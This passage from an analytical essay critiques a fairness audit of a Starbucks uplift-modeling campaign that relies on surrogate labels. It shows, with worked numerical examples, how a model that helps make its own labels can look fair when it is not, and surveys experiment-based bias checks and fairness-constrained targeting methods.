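The uplift model in this test was poor. It made more profit than sending no offers in only one of the ten campaigns, by $35. In campaign 1, choosing 10% of customers at random would have made about $6,875, slightly more than the model did. By the same calculation, the model did worse than random choice in five of the ten campaigns. Kadıoğlu and Michalský say that they were not trying to build the best model, and that companies have richer data. But their audit uses this model's predictions to fill in the labels.

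A poor model also makes the surrogate labels look better, because the gap it leaves is easy to close. In campaign 1, sending no offers at all would have closed 67% of the gap. Across the ten campaigns, it would have closed 26% on average, more than half of what the surrogate labels closed.

Sending offers according to the labels did better than sending none in every campaign. However, the labels used purchase data that the uplift model didn't have. Many of the labels go to people who bought nothing without an offer, so sending them one can't lose a sale. Following the labels would probably have done better than sending no offers even if the model's predictions had been random.

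Even recovering a large share of the profit would not show that the error rates for each group are right. Suppose an ideal policy would contact 100 people in each of two groups and earn $10 from each person. Labels would recover 44% of that profit if they correctly picked out 44 of these people in each group, or if they picked out 88 in one group and none in the other.

The direct test would calculate each group's error rates with the ideal labels and compare them with the surrogate results. Kadıoğlu and Michalský could have run it, and they mention that the ideal labels could serve as the truth, but their fairness tables give only the surrogate results.

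### The fairness results

These are the results for campaign 1. A positive gap, or a ratio above 1, means a higher rate for the first group named.

| | Older vs younger | Women vs men | Higher vs lower income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of contact rates | 1.23 | 1.86 | 2.71 |
| Gap in contact rates | 0.021 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
| Gap in true positive rates | −0.026 | 0.008 | −0.022 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.021 | 0.073 | 0.127 |

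Income and age were among the model's most important inputs. All three ratios are outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that Kadıoğlu and Michalský consider acceptable, but every gap is within their limit of ±0.2. They conclude that the additional metrics boost "confidence in the decisions of the uplift model".

They discount the ratios because a ratio can be misleading when one group is small, but neither income group was small. A ratio of 2.71 and a gap of 0.098 imply that the model contacted about 15.5% of higher-income customers and 5.7% of lower-income ones. For the overall contact rate to be 10%, higher-income customers must have made up about 43% of the test set. With roughly 2,500 observations, chance can't plausibly explain a ratio that large.

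Missing data may also have affected the income comparison. Lee found that about 12.8% of customer profiles had no income or gender. Kadıoğlu and Michalský replaced missing values with zeros. If they did this for income, they counted about one customer in eight as having a low income, whatever their actual income.

### When the model supplies half of each label

The small gap in true positive rates is the main reassurance in campaign 1, but it depends on labels the audited model helped to make. A model error can cause a bad decision and then a label that makes the decision look right.

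Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 sure things, who all have an 80% chance of buying without contact and an 85% chance with it. The model predicts both chances correctly for group A. For group B, it predicts the 85% correctly but estimates the chance without contact at only 30%, perhaps because these customers usually pay in cash and the company has few records of their purchases. The predicted uplift is therefore 5 percentage points in A and 55 in B, so the company contacts the 100 sure things in B and none of those in A.

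Of the 100 people contacted, 85 buy. Each buyer has a surrogate uplift of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If the cut-off is 0.50, all 85 get a label of 1 and count as true positives. But if contact deters nobody, only about five of them bought because they were contacted.

Suppose group B also contains 50 persuadables whom the model wrongly rates as lost causes, with a 10% chance of buying if contacted. The company doesn't contact them, and they buy nothing. Their surrogate uplift is 0.10, so they get a label of 0 and count as true negatives.

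| Group B | Audit with surrogate labels | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Should have been contacted, and were | 85 | 5 |
| Should have been contacted, but weren't | 0 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The audit gives group B a perfect true positive rate, although the campaign missed almost all of the group's persuadable members. More data would not correct this, because the same wrong predictions would produce the same wrong labels.

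Imputing labels for refused loan applicants carries a similar risk, but an auditor can train a separate model for that or check the imputed labels against a few loans granted at random. In the Starbucks audit, the decisions and labels share the same errors by design, because the model is checked partly against itself. *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) found a milder form of this problem when choosing between models that predict treatment effects. Checking the candidates against another model's estimates tends to favour whichever candidate resembles that model, which the paper calls congeniality bias.

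Ordinary measures of an uplift model's quality may not reveal the problem either. *Rethinking Causal Ranking* finds that biased models can score higher than unbiased ones on the uplift curve and the Qini curve, two standard measures of how well a model ranks people.

### Limits that a small campaign can hardly exceed

The limit of 0.2 would be too loose for this campaign even if the labels were correct. Kadıoğlu and Michalský took it from the four-fifths rule, but that rule uses the ratio of two rates, not their difference. A difference of 0.2 is small between rates of 90% and 70%, but very large when a company contacts 10% of its customers.

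Suppose the company contacts 10% of its customers but none of the 30% who belong to a minority group. It must then contact about 14% of the majority, so the gap in contact rates is about 0.14, which is within the limit of 0.2. If the model chose at random within the majority, the gap in false positive rates would also be about 0.14. With two groups of equal size, the gap in contact rates would reach the limit only if the company contacted 20% of one group and nobody in the other.

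The surrogate labels limit the true positive rate. A contacted customer who doesn't buy gets a label of 0, as long as enough customers have a positive surrogate uplift to fill the quota. The number of labels of 1 equals the number of contacts. The overall true positive rate therefore can't exceed the share of contacted customers who bought. If 15% bought, it is at most 0.15, and a gap of 0.2 between groups is unlikely. In the training data for the ten campaigns, between 2% and 25% of cases were profitable.

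The gap of 0.127 in false positive rates by income is large relative to the rates themselves. The model contacted only 5.7% of lower-income customers, so their false positive rate can't have been much above 6%, and the rate for higher-income customers must have been at least three times as high. Reporting both rates would have made this obvious.

How much a false positive matters depends on whose interests the label represents. Kadıoğlu and Michalský define the best selection from the company's point of view. Giving a free coffee to a sure thing is a mistake for the company, but the customer enjoys it as much as a persuadable would. According to these labels, higher-income customers received far more of the discounts that the company had no commercial reason to give. A customer might reasonably care more about the gap in contact rates, which can be measured without labels.

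### The case for surrogate labels

Kadıoğlu and Michalský defend their method mainly as simpler than the doubly robust estimator used in child welfare, which requires new models after the campaign. Building them takes more work, may introduce new errors, and can mean splitting a dataset that is already small. Their method reuses two models that the company already has, and works with any type of model.

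They describe the method as a special case of doubly robust estimation. But it leaves out the step that uses the chance of contact to correct the outcome model's errors, so nothing compensates when the uplift model is wrong. They acknowledge that the method may not be useful when the data are too weak to build a good model, and they recommend further study of its robustness.

Their second argument is that they don't need Kallus and Zhou's assumption for job training that the intervention never harms anyone. This is an advantage in marketing, where a badly timed message can discourage a customer from buying. However, treating the surrogate uplift as the chance that someone is a persuadable requires assuming that, among customers with the same records, whether someone would buy if contacted is unrelated to whether they would buy if not contacted. This is unlikely, since someone who would buy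 a coffee at full price would usually also buy it with a coupon.

The choice of assumption can change who gets a label. Suppose a contacted buyer had predictions of 0.90 with contact and 0.50 without, while an uncontacted non-buyer had 0.55 and 0.50. Their surrogate uplifts are 0.50 and 0.55, so the non-buyer ranks higher. If contact never puts anyone off, the order is reversed:

- Of 100 customers like the first, 90 would buy if contacted, and 40 of those would not have bought otherwise. The chance that this buyer is a persuadable is 40 / 90, or 0.44.
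- Of 100 customers like the second, 50 would not buy without contact, and contact would persuade only five of them. The chance for this non-buyer is 5 / 50, or 0.10.

Kallus and Zhou's approach works without a randomised trial if the records include everything relevant, although Kadıoğlu and Michalský say it works only with one. They say their own approach works when a model chose whom to contact, but its surrogate labels need something similar, because the company has to predict what contacted customers would have done from the behaviour of customers it did not contact.

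### Checking the model against an experiment

A randomised experiment provides a check that does not depend on the model's own predictions, because it measures the average effect of contact in each group. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, compare this with the average uplift that the model predicts for the same group:

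group bias = average predicted uplift − average effect in the experiment

If a model predicts an average uplift of 3 percentage points in both groups, but the experiment finds 3 points in A and 5 in B, the model underestimates the uplift in B by 2 points. A company using the model would send too few offers to group B.

The test used data from Booking.com, which had randomly shown or withheld a free benefit, with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. The groups were countries with at least 10,000 sessions, and the model came from a similar experiment a year earlier. The model's predictions varied much less between countries than the real effects did, because the model had pulled them towards the overall average.

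The errors were largest for small countries. The five largest countries made up more than three quarters of the data, and their estimated biases were all within one standard deviation of the country effects. Among the smallest countries, the biases ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations. Some of that spread is noise, because the experimental effect is also harder to measure in small countries.

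Noise also makes it risky to subtract the whole estimated bias from each prediction. In the Booking.com data, doing so made the largest underestimate worse by almost a full standard deviation. Persson and colleagues therefore subtract only a fraction of it, ideally

fraction = bias² / (bias² + standard error²)

With a bias of 2 points, the company would subtract 80% of the estimate if the standard error were 1 and half if it were 2. In practice, the company also has to estimate the bias in this formula. Correcting each group separately amounts to using a different cut-off for each group, which could raise legal questions if the groups are defined by race or sex. The groups at Booking.com were countries of origin.

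A model can be right on average in every group and still select the wrong people to contact within each group. The same experiment can also test for this, using the formula from the job-training audit. Suppose the model would select 10% of each group, and contact raises the purchase rate by an average of 2 percentage points among the people it would reject. If the effect among those selected is 10 points in group A and 4 in group B, the true positive rates are 0.36 and 0.18. This again assumes that contact never discourages anyone from buying, but none of the labels come from the model.

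*Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling* (Wilson, 2026) describes a method, developed at Meta, for finding groups worth checking. It summarises a model's predictions as a small decision tree that divides customers into a few groups, then uses separate data to test whether contact helps or harms each group on average and whether some groups benefit more than others. The method limits the chance of making even one false claim across all these tests. An auditor could use it to check whether contact really puts some customers off.

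### Building fairness into the campaign

Other recent methods aim to make campaigns fairer without identifying responders. *FairITR* (2026) trains treatment rules to give each group a similar chance of each treatment, a criterion close to demographic parity. On one of its datasets, Email, the resulting rule performed about as well as most alternatives. Leaving the protected characteristic out of the inputs did not reliably make the other methods fairer.

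Equal contact can still lead to unequal results. Idan and Li (2025), in *Responsible Uplift Modeling*, imagine Amazon promoting a service by offering a Whole Foods coupon to the same share of Black and other customers. If Black neighbourhoods have fewer of these shops, the coupon is worth less to residents, and fewer of them will sign up. Idan and Li therefore penalise gaps in the predicted sign-up rate while training the model. The company can later observe the actual rates, so it doesn't need responder labels. But these rates include sure things, who would have signed up anyway, so a gap may have existed before the campaign. Too strong a penalty can also make the predictions less accurate and cause the gap in outcomes to grow again.

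*Uplift modeling with continuous treatments* (2024) lets a company limit the gaps between groups in both what people receive and what results when it chooses how much to give each person, such as the size of a discount. The company knows the gap in discounts exactly because it sets them, but it can only estimate the gap in results in advance.

A company could also predict which customers are most likely to leave, instead of which ones an offer would persuade to stay, and many retention campaigns choose their targets this way. The company eventually finds out whether each uncontacted customer left, so the label is missing only for those it contacted, as in child welfare. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) uses predictions of who will leave and defers uplift models, which estimate the effect of an offer, to future research. It notes that uplift models can make retention campaigns more profitable,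 but that one model of who will leave can serve several campaigns.

Whichever target a company chooses, its model may underserve groups for which it has little data. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) warns that underserved groups may have noisier estimates and receive fewer offers, which leaves the company with less data on how they respond. It recommends audits by group and randomised holdouts, in which the company decides at random who gets an offer.

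Random offers cost far less than random loans because the company risks a coupon instead of a default, but they require many people. If about 10% of customers buy, a company that contacted 10,000 randomly chosen people in a group and left another 10,000 alone would measure the average effect to within about 0.8 percentage points. To measure the effect as precisely among the 10% whom the model would select, the company would need ten times as many people or would have to sample more heavily from that 10%.
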